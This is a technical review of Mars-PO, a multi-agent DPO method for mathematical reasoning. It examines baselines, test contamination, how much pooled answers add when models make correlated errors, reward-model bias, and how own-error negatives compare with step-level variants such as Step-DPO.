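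Some evidence also suggests that pairs close to the learner's own writing should do well. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) compares two sets of roughly 70,000 correct-against-wrong pairs for training small models. One set came from a model distilled from a 235-billion-parameter system, and the other from models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The pairs from the smaller models gave slightly better results for learners with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The paper's explanation is that a small learner often cannot reproduce the stronger model's chosen answers. This is only indirect evidence about Mars-PO, because the comparison measured how well the models abstained from answering, and both answers in each pair came from the same source.

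Qwen's results are the best reason to suspect a problem with the baseline itself. If Qwen supplies most of the pool, then its Mars-PO pairs, like its own pairs, mostly set its own correct answers against its own wrong ones. Yet on GSM8K it scores 95.75% after one round of Mars-PO and 90.14% after DPO plus NLL. Ranking would have to account for most of that 5.6-point difference, but choosing among correct solutions to grade-school problems seems unlikely to matter so much to a model that already solves nearly all of them. An unlucky setting or a bug in the own-pair runs seems at least as likely an explanation.

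Released code or training data would make this easy to check, but the page for Lou and colleagues' paper on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, links to no model, dataset or demonstration. No independent replication of the three-agent experiment seems to have appeared. A replication should probably start with the own-pair baseline, because a version of that baseline that improved Llama by even a few points would remove most of Mars-PO's apparent lead.

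### Whether the models had seen the problems

MATH has been public since 2021, so a model trained on a large crawl of the web may have been trained on the test problems and their solutions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of this by giving models the first part of each MATH-500 problem to continue. Given the first 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base version of the Qwen agent, reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the correct final answer 53.6% of the time. For the base version of Llama, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%.

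The same Qwen model could not complete the text of any of the truncated problems from a set released in May 2025, after the model's own release, and it answered only 2% of them correctly. This contrast is hard to explain unless the model had seen much of MATH-500 in training.

The instruction-tuned models that Lou and colleagues used differ less from each other. Given 60% of each problem's text, the Qwen agent answered 31.8% of the problems correctly and the Llama agent 15.0%. With the full text they scored 83.6% and 43.6%, so both kept a bit more than a third of their accuracy. Some of the correct answers from partial text may be lucky guesses, because the check looked only at the final answer. But the figures suggest that Llama may have seen some of the problems too, so they don't clearly separate a contaminated agent from an uncontaminated one.

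Contamination makes Qwen's starting score a doubtful measure of its reasoning. It matters less for Qwen's gain, which is very small. Llama's gain is hard to attribute to leaked test answers, because Mars-PO trains on a separate set of problems. Answers Qwen had memorized could reach Llama only through training problems that closely resembled test problems.

An effect on the pool is more likely. Qwen may also have memorised solutions to the training problems, since they are just as public. Its contributions would then partly repeat the written solutions that come with MATH, which Llama could have learned from without any other agents. This is a guess, because Wu and colleagues did not test the training problems.

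Their work does give one reason to take Llama's improvement more seriously. They trained several models using reinforcement learning with deliberately useless rewards, including random ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved on MATH-500, which Wu and colleagues attribute mainly to the training drawing out memorised answers. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved little or got worse. So Llama's MATH score does not seem to rise with just any training, although DPO might behave differently from the reinforcement learning they used.

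Formatting could still account for some of the gain. Wu and colleagues found that the base Qwen model scored 72.2% on MATH-500 with a plain prompt and 50.6% with its official chat format. Much of its apparent improvement from reinforcement learning came from getting used to that format. In their tests, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct scored between 38% and 44%, well below the 50.4% that Lou and colleagues measured on the full test set. Scores on MATH-500 have a standard error of about 2 points, so differences in prompting or answer extraction probably explain part of the gap. If such details can move Llama's score by several points, learning to lay out answers as Qwen does might move it too. Counting the Llama answers marked wrong only because the program could not find a final answer, before and after training, would show how much of the 7.4-point gain this explains.

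Using new problems would help address the possibility that Qwen memorised published solutions. Wu and colleagues built a program that generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, which cannot have been in any model's training data. On these, accurate rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while random and incorrect rewards gave no reliable benefit. Mars-PO has no comparable test. Its three agents could sample answers to such expressions, pool them and train exactly as before, though arithmetic is a narrow part of mathematics.

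## The pooled correct answer as the positive

Whether the pool contains correct solutions that the learner lacks depends on how often each agent succeeds and how similar their failures are. It is harder to tell if the learner can use those solutions, because the closest experiments used supervised training or general chat data.

### How much a pool adds

Coverage is the probability that a set of samples contains at least one correct answer. If agent *k* solves a problem with probability *p_k* on each attempt and makes *n_k* attempts, then

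$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \prod_{k=1}^{K} (1-p_k)^{n_k}$$

Each factor in the product is the probability that all of one agent's attempts fail.

Suppose agents A, B and C each make 30 attempts at a problem, with success probabilities of 0, 0.02 and 0.10 per attempt. A will never find a correct answer, but the pool fails with probability 1 × 0.98^30 × 0.90^30, or about 0.02, so its coverage is about 0.98. If all three agents had a success rate of 0.02, the pool's coverage would be 1 − 0.98^90, or about 0.84, which any one of them would also reach with 90 attempts of its own.

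| Success rates of A, B and C | Pool, 30 attempts each | A alone, 90 attempts | B alone, 90 attempts | C alone, 90 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.02, 0.10 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.84 | over 0.999 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In the unequal case, C alone would do slightly better with all 90 attempts than the pool does. A pool beats its best member only if different agents are best at different problems. For instance, one agent might solve hard geometry problems on 10% of attempts and never solve hard number theory problems, while another does the reverse. With 45 attempts each per problem, the two together solve about 99% of both kinds. Either one alone, with 90 attempts per problem, solves nearly all of one kind and none of the other.

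This matters only for problems the learner finds very hard, since 30 attempts will usually produce a correct answer to the others. Even the weakest agent in Mars-PO started above 85% on GSM8K, so missing answers probably explain little of the improvement there. Extra attempts can also replace extra agents, except on problems the model never solves, where only another model or a written solution can help. According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), one model's coverage of a benchmark rises slowly towards a ceiling set by those problems.

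Counting the problems that the learner missed and another agent solved would overstate the pool's contribution. When the three agents have equal success rates of 0.02, each has a 55% chance of failing all 30 of its attempts at a problem, and the other two have a 70% chance of finding a correct answer in their combined 60 attempts. The pool would therefore appear to help a given agent on 38% of these problems, even though the agent would have been just as likely to find a correct answer with 90 attempts of its own.

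Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, measured how large this kind of illusion can be. They trained five copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same geometry problems, changing only the random seed, and drew 16 answers from each copy to each of 240 test problems. They counted a problem as solved if a copy's estimated success rate was at least 10%. Picking the best copy for each problem appeared to solve 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single copy. When they randomly shuffled each problem's right and wrong answers among the five copies, the apparent advantage was still 9.6 points on average.

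Training copies on two different datasets made little difference at first, but longer training on more problems created real specialists. Picking the better of two then had an apparent advantage of 5.4 points, compared with 3.2 after shuffling. Cakiroglu and colleagues did not test models from different families. Mars-PO's three agents come from three developers, so they probably differ more than these copies did. The same shuffling test would work on Mars-PO's samples without further training.

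### Models often fail together

The coverage formula treats attempts as independent once the success rates are fixed, which is reasonable because each agent samples without seeing the others' answers. But the agents' success rates tend to be low on the same problems.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar the mistakes of 130 models were on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Their score compares the observed agreement between two models with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

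$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means that they always agree. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

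Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found much the same with a simpler measure, which was how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random wrong choices. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared developers and, where they had the data, shared architecture and similar size.

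Neither result directly measures a pool's coverage. If every agent fails, the pool has no correct answer, whether the agents made the same mistake or different ones. The figure from Kim and colleagues describes which mistakes two models make when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. The κ score mixes the two. Still, both results make it unlikely that good models fail independently of each other.

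Pairwise figures also don't determine how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) makes this point with a standard result from probability theory. If three agents each fail on half of all problems, and any two fail independently, all three might fail together on a quarter of the problems or on none.

In the paper's measurements, all the models failed on the same 5.2% of MATH-500 problems, about 2.5 times the rate predicted by a statistical model calibrated to the pairwise correlations. But for each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of the 52 models tested answered correctly. The MATH-500 figure is probably too high, because the best models score above 98% on that test in other evaluations. Differences in grading or in which problems counted could account for much of the excess.

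More recent models still complement each other on unusual problems. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a test of human-written puzzles, all nine current models solved 25.9% of a common set and none solved 8.8%. On each of the remaining puzzles, about two thirds of the set, at least one model succeeded and at least one failed. Claude Opus 4.8 was the best partner for the strongest model, GPT-6.1, solving 18 puzzles that GPT-6.1 missed. Its successor, Opus 5.5, solved only 12 that GPT-6.1 missed. Some of this is presumably luck of the kind Cakiroglu and colleagues describe, but it suggests choosing models for what they add to the others as well as for their accuracy.

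### What ranking does to the pool

Coverage depends only on whether the pool has any correct answer. When it has many, the ranking determines which agents' answers are used as positives, and an agent whose answers score even modestly higher can supply most of them.

Suppose each Mars-PO agent draws 30 answers to a problem, and Qwen gets 25 right while DeepSeek and Llama get 15 each. Qwen then has 45% of the 55 correct answers. Suppose also that each agent's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that the pool keeps the five highest-scoring correct answers. If Qwen's average score is half a standard deviation higher than the others', it supplies about two thirds of the pool. If its average is a full standard deviation higher, it supplies about 85%. These score advantages are invented for illustration.

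Qwen may have an advantage beyond its better mathematics. Lou and colleagues chose Qwen's own reward model as the ranker because they considered the Qwen models "significantly superior to their peers". *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, found that reward models score outputs from their own base model or its family slightly higher than other reward models do.

Ordinary language models asked to judge answers show a related bias. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct mark answers right or wrong without a key. It passed 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). Across nine judges, models got higher marks when their mistakes resembled the judge's, even after accounting for accuracy. Mars-PO's answer check prevents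 this sort of bias from letting wrong answers into the pool, but the bias can still affect how the right answers are ranked.

However, models do not always favour their own writing. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight preferred their own outputs, nine preferred other models' outputs, and three showed no clear preference. So one would have to measure the Mars-PO ranker's bias before correcting for it.

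If Qwen supplies nearly all the positives, Mars-PO is close to distilling Qwen into DeepSeek and Llama, and Qwen has little to gain. The results fit this explanation fairly well, though DeepSeek's small gain shows that access to a stronger model's answers doesn't guarantee a large improvement.

Even a strongly biased ranker could still choose the weaker agents' correct answers on problems that Qwen never solves, because Qwen has no correct answers there to compete with them. In principle, Qwen could learn from these answers. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels produced by smaller ones that had been fine-tuned for the task. On average across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model started at 75.1%, the smaller one scored 4.1 points higher, and training raised the larger one's score by 7.4 points.

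The larger model learned some things from the smaller one. It scored 42.2% on questions that the smaller model got right and a copy of the larger model trained on true labels got wrong. The larger model also gained more when the two models' mistakes were less alike, though the correlation between similarity and gain weakened from −0.85 to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. These tasks used labels rather than worked solutions, so the results are only a rough guide to mathematics. Qwen's gain of 0.3 points on MATH suggests that it either saw few problems that only the other models could solve or learned little from their solutions.

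### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning are most likely on hard problems, where pooling should help most. Suppose a model solves an easy problem by sound reasoning 60% of the time and gets the right answer by luck 1% of the time. Fewer than 2% of its correct answers then rest on faulty reasoning. On a hard problem, it might succeed by sound reasoning 0.5% of the time and by luck 1% of the time, so two thirds of its correct answers rest on faulty reasoning. Drawing more samples makes a correct final answer more likely but doesn't change that proportion.

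Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, classified solutions from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning. Some generalized from a few cases. Others assumed that a triangle was equilateral when the problem did not say so, or contained errors that cancelled out. In what the paper calls miracle steps, the right result simply appears after a failed derivation.

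Memory may explain many of the miracle steps. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely replies for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed solution. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, the model found a soundly reasoned solution to only 26.7% of the problems in 1,024 attempts. The figure was 31.2 points higher when only final answers were checked.

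Stronger models make these errors too. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems on which every correct answer from the small model had been unsound. GPT-5 answered 29 of them correctly, but its reasoning was flawed in four of those cases. o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them with flawed reasoning. These rates are unusually high because of how the problems were chosen, but a stronger agent in the pool would evidently remove many, but not all, of the flawed solutions.

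The ranker may do little to filter out the rest. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people checked solutions line by line, including ones that the same Qwen reward model had picked from many samples. Picking the best-scored answer did not significantly reduce the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning. If a pool contains only one correct answer, ranking can't help unless it also rejects answers below some minimum score, and Lou and colleagues do not mention one.

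A pair whose positive has flawed reasoning may still be useful, since most of the steps may be sound. But it can teach a model to give a remembered answer without deriving it, and the answer check will keep rewarding that habit in later rounds.

### Learning from an answer the learner would not have written

DPO starts every pair at the same weight, even when the learner had almost no chance of producing the pooled answer. But such an answer changes which tokens drive the learning. When training raises a token's log-probability, the gradient on that token's logit is one minus its probability. A token with probability 0.95 under the learner contributes 0.05, while one with probability 0.01 contributes 0.99. Training on another model's solution therefore concentrates on the places where the two models write differently. Some of these differences are mathematical steps the learner hasn't learned,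 but others are just wording.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested whether learners of different sizes benefit from a stronger teacher. They trained ten Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on worked solutions to the 7,500 MATH training problems. In one comparison, the solutions came from either a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model or a 3-billion-parameter one. The training was supervised and used no rejected answers. The table gives the average score over five mathematics tests for six of the learners.

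| Learner | Trained on 72B solutions | Trained on 3B solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.6 | 25.1 |

The smallest learners did better with the smaller teacher, and Qwen2.5-7B did much better with the larger one. Long, reflective solutions were likewise worse than short ones for learners of up to 3 billion parameters, and better for learners of 7 billion or more. All three Mars-PO agents have at least 7 billion parameters, and their pooled answers come from models of about their own size, so the difficulty Li and colleagues describe is probably not serious for Mars-PO.

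The result for Llama-3.1-8B, which is also one of the Mars-PO agents, deserves less confidence. A single extra correct answer on one of the five tests, which has 40 problems, would produce its 0.5-point difference. The model also finished well below the 3-billion-parameter Llama, so something in its training may have gone wrong. Because the table compares teachers, it doesn't show whether training on either set of solutions improved on the untrained model.

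Li and colleagues also looked at which tokens changed most in rank after training on long reasoning or on the larger teacher's solutions. Most were stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". This fits the arithmetic above, and it means some of what a model learns from a pooled answer may have little to do with mathematics.

Small learners did best with a mixture of solutions from large and small teachers. Qwen2.5-3B reached 65.8% on MATH when a fifth of its training solutions came from the 72-billion-parameter teacher and the rest from the 3-billion-parameter one. It scored 57.5% with only the larger teacher and 60.3% with only the smaller one. A pool of answers from several models might offer the same benefit, provided the ranker does not discard the simpler solutions.

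### How much the quality of the chosen answer matters

It seems sensible to give a learner the best of other models' answers. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* by varying one side of the pair at a time. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been through supervised training, and used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt. The table shows the range of scores with UltraFeedback, their larger prompt set, which contains general instructions. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the learner's answers to those of a reference model.

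| What varied | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer, from low to best, always against the worst | 25.8 to 36.5 | 78.6 to 80.4 |
| Rejected answer, from worst to high, always against the best | 33.6 to 36.5 | 79.0 to 80.8 |

On AlpacaEval, the chosen answer clearly matters more. In a further test that held the gap in quality between the two answers roughly constant, better chosen answers raised the score by 7 to 9 points. Changing the gap while keeping the same chosen answers changed the score by only about 1 point.

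The paper concludes that, in general, the quality of the chosen answers matters most, but its GSM8K results don't support this for mathematics. The score moved by 1.8 points whether the chosen or the rejected answers varied, and by 0.9 points in both cases with the smaller prompt set. These differences are close to the noise, and the training data consisted of general prompts, so the experiment leaves open whether better-ranked solutions help with mathematics. In Mars-PO, every chosen answer is already correct, so "better" can only mean ranked higher by the ranker.

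Pan and colleagues also have a theoretical result that nearly describes Mars-PO. It assumes that the chosen answers come from a fixed outside source and the rejected answers from the learner as it trains. For small β, the DPO gradient is then approximately that of supervised training on the chosen answers, plus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. In their experiments, the two methods scored 79.7% and 79.5% on GSM8K with the larger prompt set, and 78.6% and 78.7% with the smaller one.

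This seems to conflict with the Mars-PO results, where training on pairs beat supervised training on the pool by 4.6 points for Llama on MATH. The likely reason is that Mars-PO rejects only wrong answers, while the theorem assumes that rejected answers are a random sample of everything the learner writes. If one samples from a model and averages the gradients of the log-probabilities, the result is zero, because the probabilities must always sum to one. So a random sample of rejected answers has almost no effect at first. For a learner that solves a problem with probability *p*, the same fact gives

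$$p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta \mid \text{correct}\big] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta \mid \text{wrong}\big] = 0$$

Pushing down the learner's wrong answers is therefore the same, on average, as pushing up its own correct answers with a strength of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of the time it solves the problem. When *p* is 50%, this push is as strong as the one towards the pooled answer. When *p* is 2%, it is about a fiftieth as strong, and when *p* is zero, there is no push.

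This holds only for the first steps of each round, before the sampled errors go out of date. But it suggests that the pairs have different effects on problems the learner sometimes solves and problems it never solves. In the first group, they reinforce the learner's own correct solutions along with the pooled one. In the second, they initially do little more than train it to imitate another model, and their benefit depends on whether it can learn from an unfamiliar answer. Training on each group separately would show which one produced Llama's gain.

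### Pooling without an answer key

Many problems have no known answer to check against, but a vote can supply the labels. In MACA, a debate method from Samanta and colleagues, the majority's solutions become the chosen answers and the minority's become the rejected ones.

Samanta and colleagues trained four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, each on 1,500 problems from one dataset at a time. DPO raised the accuracy of the largest, a Llama model, from 22.9% to 46.0% on MATH and from 57.9% to 77.4% on GSM8K when it answered alone. Supervised training on the majority's solutions left its MATH accuracy almost unchanged, at 23.2%, and lowered its GSM8K accuracy to 42.1%. As in Mars-PO, the contrast with rejected answers seems to have been essential.

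The starting scores are low partly because Samanta and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens and stored the models' parameters at reduced precision to save computation. Many solutions to MATH problems don't fit in 256 tokens, so a model could improve by learning to be brief. They report that the gains persist without the limit, so brevity doesn't fully explain them. The headline figures still aren't comparable with Lou and colleagues'.

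Majority-vote labels worked about as well as true labels. Samanta and colleagues trained the same Llama model by reinforcement learning with each kind of label, then had three copies debate the test problems. The score on MATH was 44.8% with majority labels and 48.6% with true labels. On GSM8K, it was 84.2% with majority labels and 83.2% with true labels.

The debate itself may also matter. DPO on the results of a simple vote, without debate, raised the Llama model's MATH score by 3.7 points, compared with 17.1 when the training used the debates. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) found that debate did not significantly improve a Qwen model's test-time accuracy over independent sampling and voting on either of two datasets (changes of 0.4 and 0.0 points). This does not contradict the training results, but it makes it less likely that debate helps mainly by making the labels more accurate.

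The main danger is that the copies share an error. If two of three copies make the same mistake and the third gets the problem right, the wrong solution becomes the chosen answer and the right one becomes the rejected answer. DPO then trains the model away from the correct solution. Drawing more samples does not fix this, because a larger vote only makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, even if that answer is wrong.

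Weak models can also fail to reach a consensus. Before training, the three copies of the smallest model gave three different answers to 45.6% of GSM8K problems, so a random tie-break decided which one counted as correct. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a reasonably competent starting model and can amplify that model's existing biases.

Using different models instead of copies of one model should reduce the risk, but perhaps not by much. Suppose two of three agents are wrong on a four-option question. If they choose among the wrong options at random, they agree, and outvote the correct agent, a third of the time. At the rate of agreement Kim and colleagues found, this happens about 60% of the time. Open-ended mathematics allows more varied wrong answers, though models that misread a problem in the same way will still agree. With an answer key, Mars-PO only loses a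 training problem when every agent shares a mistake. If a vote decides the correct answer instead, the mistake goes unnoticed when the agents are unanimous, and otherwise becomes the answer the learner is trained to give.

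## The learner's own failures as the negatives

Each agent in Mars-PO trains against wrong answers that it wrote itself. Lou and colleagues argue that these answers capture its "unique failure modes", so the pairs target its particular weaknesses. Part of this argument follows from how DPO works. Evidence for the rest has to come from related experiments, because Lou and colleagues never trained an agent against another agent's errors.

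### Where the probability goes

A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. When a gradient step lowers the log-probability of a token *y* in a rejected answer, the logits change in proportion to

$$\Delta z_y = -(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\pi_v \quad \text{for every other token } v$$

where π is a token's current probability. The rejected token's logit falls, and the other logits rise in proportion to how likely those tokens already were.

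Suppose that partway through a problem the learner has four ways to continue: the correct one, a common mistake, a second mistake and a rare mistake. The table shows how one large step (step size 1) changes their probabilities.

| | Correct | Common mistake | Second mistake | Rare mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 10% | 60% | 29% | 1% |
| After pushing down the common mistake | 12.1% | 44.2% | 42.6% | 1.1% |
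| After pushing down the rare mistake | 6.9% | 68.5% | 24.3% | 0.2% |

Lowering the probability of the common mistake frees about 16 points, but nearly all of that goes to the second mistake and only 2 points go to the correct continuation. If the correct continuation had been the one at 29%, it would have gained almost 14. A rejected answer doesn't indicate which alternative is right, so the result depends on which alternatives already had high probability.

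Pushing down the rare mistake frees less than one percentage point of probability. It also makes the correct continuation less likely and the common mistake more likely, because the push on the rejected token's logit doesn't shrink when the token is unlikely. The push is 0.99 for the rare mistake and only 0.4 for the common one. Another model's wrong answer probably contains more tokens that are unlikely under the learner, so using it as the negative could do some harm as well as waste effort. This is a better argument for using the learner's own errors as negatives than the one Lou and colleagues give.

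The chosen answer offsets some of this. At the first position where the two answers differ, the pushes on every candidate token except the two that differ cancel exactly. After that, the answers have different contexts, and the chosen answer can affect the rest of the rejected one only indirectly, through shared parameters. Another model's solution usually diverges from the learner's mistake within the first few words, which leaves most of the rejected answer without a direct offset.

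The shift towards whatever the model already found most likely is called the squeezing effect. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), it is stronger when the rejected answer was already improbable. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) measured it in Pythia-410M, a small open model, after DPO on general chat preferences. Log-probability fell by 11.9 for the chosen answers and by 26.4 for the rejected answers, but rose by 5.9 for the model's most likely output. The paper reproduced a similar shift in logistic regression with several classes, so the effect is not specific to language models.

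A learner's own errors can also become improbable during training. With β at 0.1, the log-ratios in the Pythia experiment would give a margin of about 1.4, and the pair's weight would still be 0.19, more than a third of its starting value. DPO would therefore keep lowering the probability of an answer that the learner had almost stopped giving. Mars-PO makes three passes over its pairs before sampling new ones, so this probably happens to some of its negatives too.

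### Training on wrong answers alone

If a model's own errors are useful, it might improve from them without any chosen answers. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, using reinforcement learning on the 7,500 MATH training problems. They sampled eight answers to each problem and trained one copy of the model only to reinforce correct answers and another only to penalize wrong ones. For comparison, they also used GRPO, a standard method that learns from both. The table gives the coverage of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer, for one sample and for 256. AIME 2025 is a set of 30 competition problems.

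| Trained on | MATH, 1 sample | MATH, 256 samples | AIME 2025, 1 sample | AIME 2025, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training only against the model's own wrong answers raised single-sample accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, almost as much as GRPO did, and left coverage at 256 samples (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) unchanged. Training only on correct answers lowered that coverage by 5.7 points. On AIME, the differences at 256 samples amount to only a few problems.

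Pushing down a learner's wrong answers is on average equivalent to pushing up its correct ones, so the difference between the two copies must come from training on a small sample. Pushing up the few correct answers in the sample takes probability from everything else, including other correct solutions, while pushing down the wrong ones gives probability to everything else the model finds likely. DPO also learns from a limited sample, so the particular errors in its pairs should matter too.

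Training against its own wrong answers helps a learner only if it can already produce good alternatives. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved 63% of the MATH problems on a single attempt. The study's other model, Qwen3-4B, can reason at length before answering or answer more directly. Training its direct mode on wrong answers raised its MATH score to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it already reached in its longer mode. Zhu and colleagues interpret the method as refining what a model knows. On problems the learner almost never solves, it still needs a correct answer from the pool.

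Both models come from the Qwen family, and Wu and colleagues showed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can improve on MATH-500 even with random rewards. The gain on AIME 2025 is more convincing because that competition took place after the model's release. Zhu and colleagues also found that performance declined after hundreds of steps of training on wrong answers alone. Adding the correct answers at a tenth of the weight avoided the decline and gave 76.6% on MATH with one sample. These results support training on the learner's own errors, but every wrong answer came from the learner, so they don't establish whether another model's errors would work as well.

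### A stronger model's solution against the learner's mistake

Before Mars-PO, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data*. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K and MATH. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B on these, then paired each solution with a wrong answer from the fine-tuned learner. Mars-PO gives Llama much the same kind of pair whenever Qwen supplies the pooled answer.

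Standard DPO on these pairs did not improve the fine-tuned model. Adjusting β did not fully prevent a loss of accuracy, and the results got worse as the number of problems grew.

The same pairs became useful when Setlur and colleagues rejected only part of each wrong answer. They estimated how likely the learner was to reach the correct answer from each step of its solution by sampling continuations from that point. If *Q_i* is this probability after step *i*, the step's advantage is

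$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

Suppose the chance of success is 60% after the second step, 55% after the third and 5% after the fourth. The fourth step has an advantage of −50 points, so it is probably where the solution went wrong. Setlur and colleagues cut off each wrong answer after the first step from which the learner was unlikely to recover, and used only the text up to that point as the negative. With these shorter negatives, accuracy kept improving as they added problems, and it matched that of supervised training on about eight times as much synthetic data.

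This makes the success of whole-answer negatives in Mars-PO somewhat surprising. One difference is that Setlur and colleagues' learner had already trained on the correct solutions before DPO began, so the wrong answers were the main new information. In Mars-PO the pooled solutions were new to Llama, and the NLL term trained it to imitate them, so its gain may have come more from the positives than the negatives. But supervised training on the pool barely helped Llama, which is evidence against this explanation unless the learning rate in that run was too low.

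Setlur and colleagues also found that the learner's own correct solutions were better training data than the stronger models' solutions. With one solution per problem, supervised training on the learner's own solutions gave accuracy more than a point higher. They think this is because a model can fit text similar to its own writing without memorising it. Their results therefore support using a particular kind of the learner's own errors as negatives, but cast some doubt on taking the correct answers from other models.

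### Correct steps inside wrong solutions

The shorter negatives probably helped because much of a wrong solution can be right. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of finding the smallest positive *x* for which *x* + 4609 leaves the same remainder as 2104 when divided by 12. The model correctly rearranges the problem and calculates 2104 − 4609 = −2505. It then adds 12 × 210 and gets 30 instead of 15, so it answers 6 instead of 3. DPO on the whole answer trains the model to make the three correct steps less likely, along with the bad addition.

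Averaging over many wrong answers removes some of this problem. Suppose a learner starts with the right method on half its attempts and fails on 60% of those attempts. On the other half, it starts with a wrong method and always fails. Then 80% of its answers are wrong, and 37.5% of those wrong answers start with the right method. That is less than the method's 50% share of all answers, so pushing down a large sample of wrong answers makes the right method more likely relative to the wrong one. A single wrong answer, however, has a 37.5% chance of pushing the learner away from the right method. The penalty on correct steps is therefore partly noise, and it is worst when there are few wrong answers per problem.

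Averaging doesn't help when the sound method fails more often than a bad one. On a hard problem, a proper derivation might fail 95% of the time because it has many steps, while guessing a small whole number fails only 90% of the time. Lowering the probability of entire wrong answers would then favour guessing.

Step-DPO avoids both problems by comparing single steps. Lai and colleagues sample a wrong solution from the model and have GPT-4 or a person find the first bad step. The model then continues from the correct steps before it until it reaches the right answer, and the first step of that continuation is the chosen step, paired against the bad one. Both steps follow the same text, so the loss neither rewards nor penalizes the earlier steps.

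They compared this with DPO on whole answers, using 5,000 pairs in each case. The table gives accuracy on MATH in per cent.

| Model | Before | DPO on whole answers | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2-72B, fine-tuned | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |

Step-DPO scores 0.8 points higher with the smaller model and 1.6 points higher with the larger. The standard error of each difference is about 1 point if the scores are treated as independent, so the results favour Step-DPO but are not conclusive.

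Lai and colleagues also used Step-DPO to train DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, one of the Mars-PO agents. Its MATH score rose from 51.7% to 53.2% and its GSM8K score from 88.2% to 88.7%. Mars-PO raised the same model's MATH score by 1.8 points in the first round and 2.3 points in all. More precisely targeted pairs from a single model therefore produced most of the MATH gain that DeepSeek got from the pool, though Mars-PO did better on GSM8K. The comparison is rough because the training problems differed and Step-DPO required help to locate the errors.

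Later methods reduce the need for that help. Xu, Mao and colleagues object in *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) that Step-DPO relies on people or GPT-4 and ignores every step except the first bad one. They train a process reward model to score individual steps and use its scores across the whole solution. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also used a process reward model to label the steps for its version of Step-DPO. *GPO* (2025), which trains from the critical steps of a solution, improved on ordinary DPO in all seven scores of one comparison, by 1.1 to 6.7 points.

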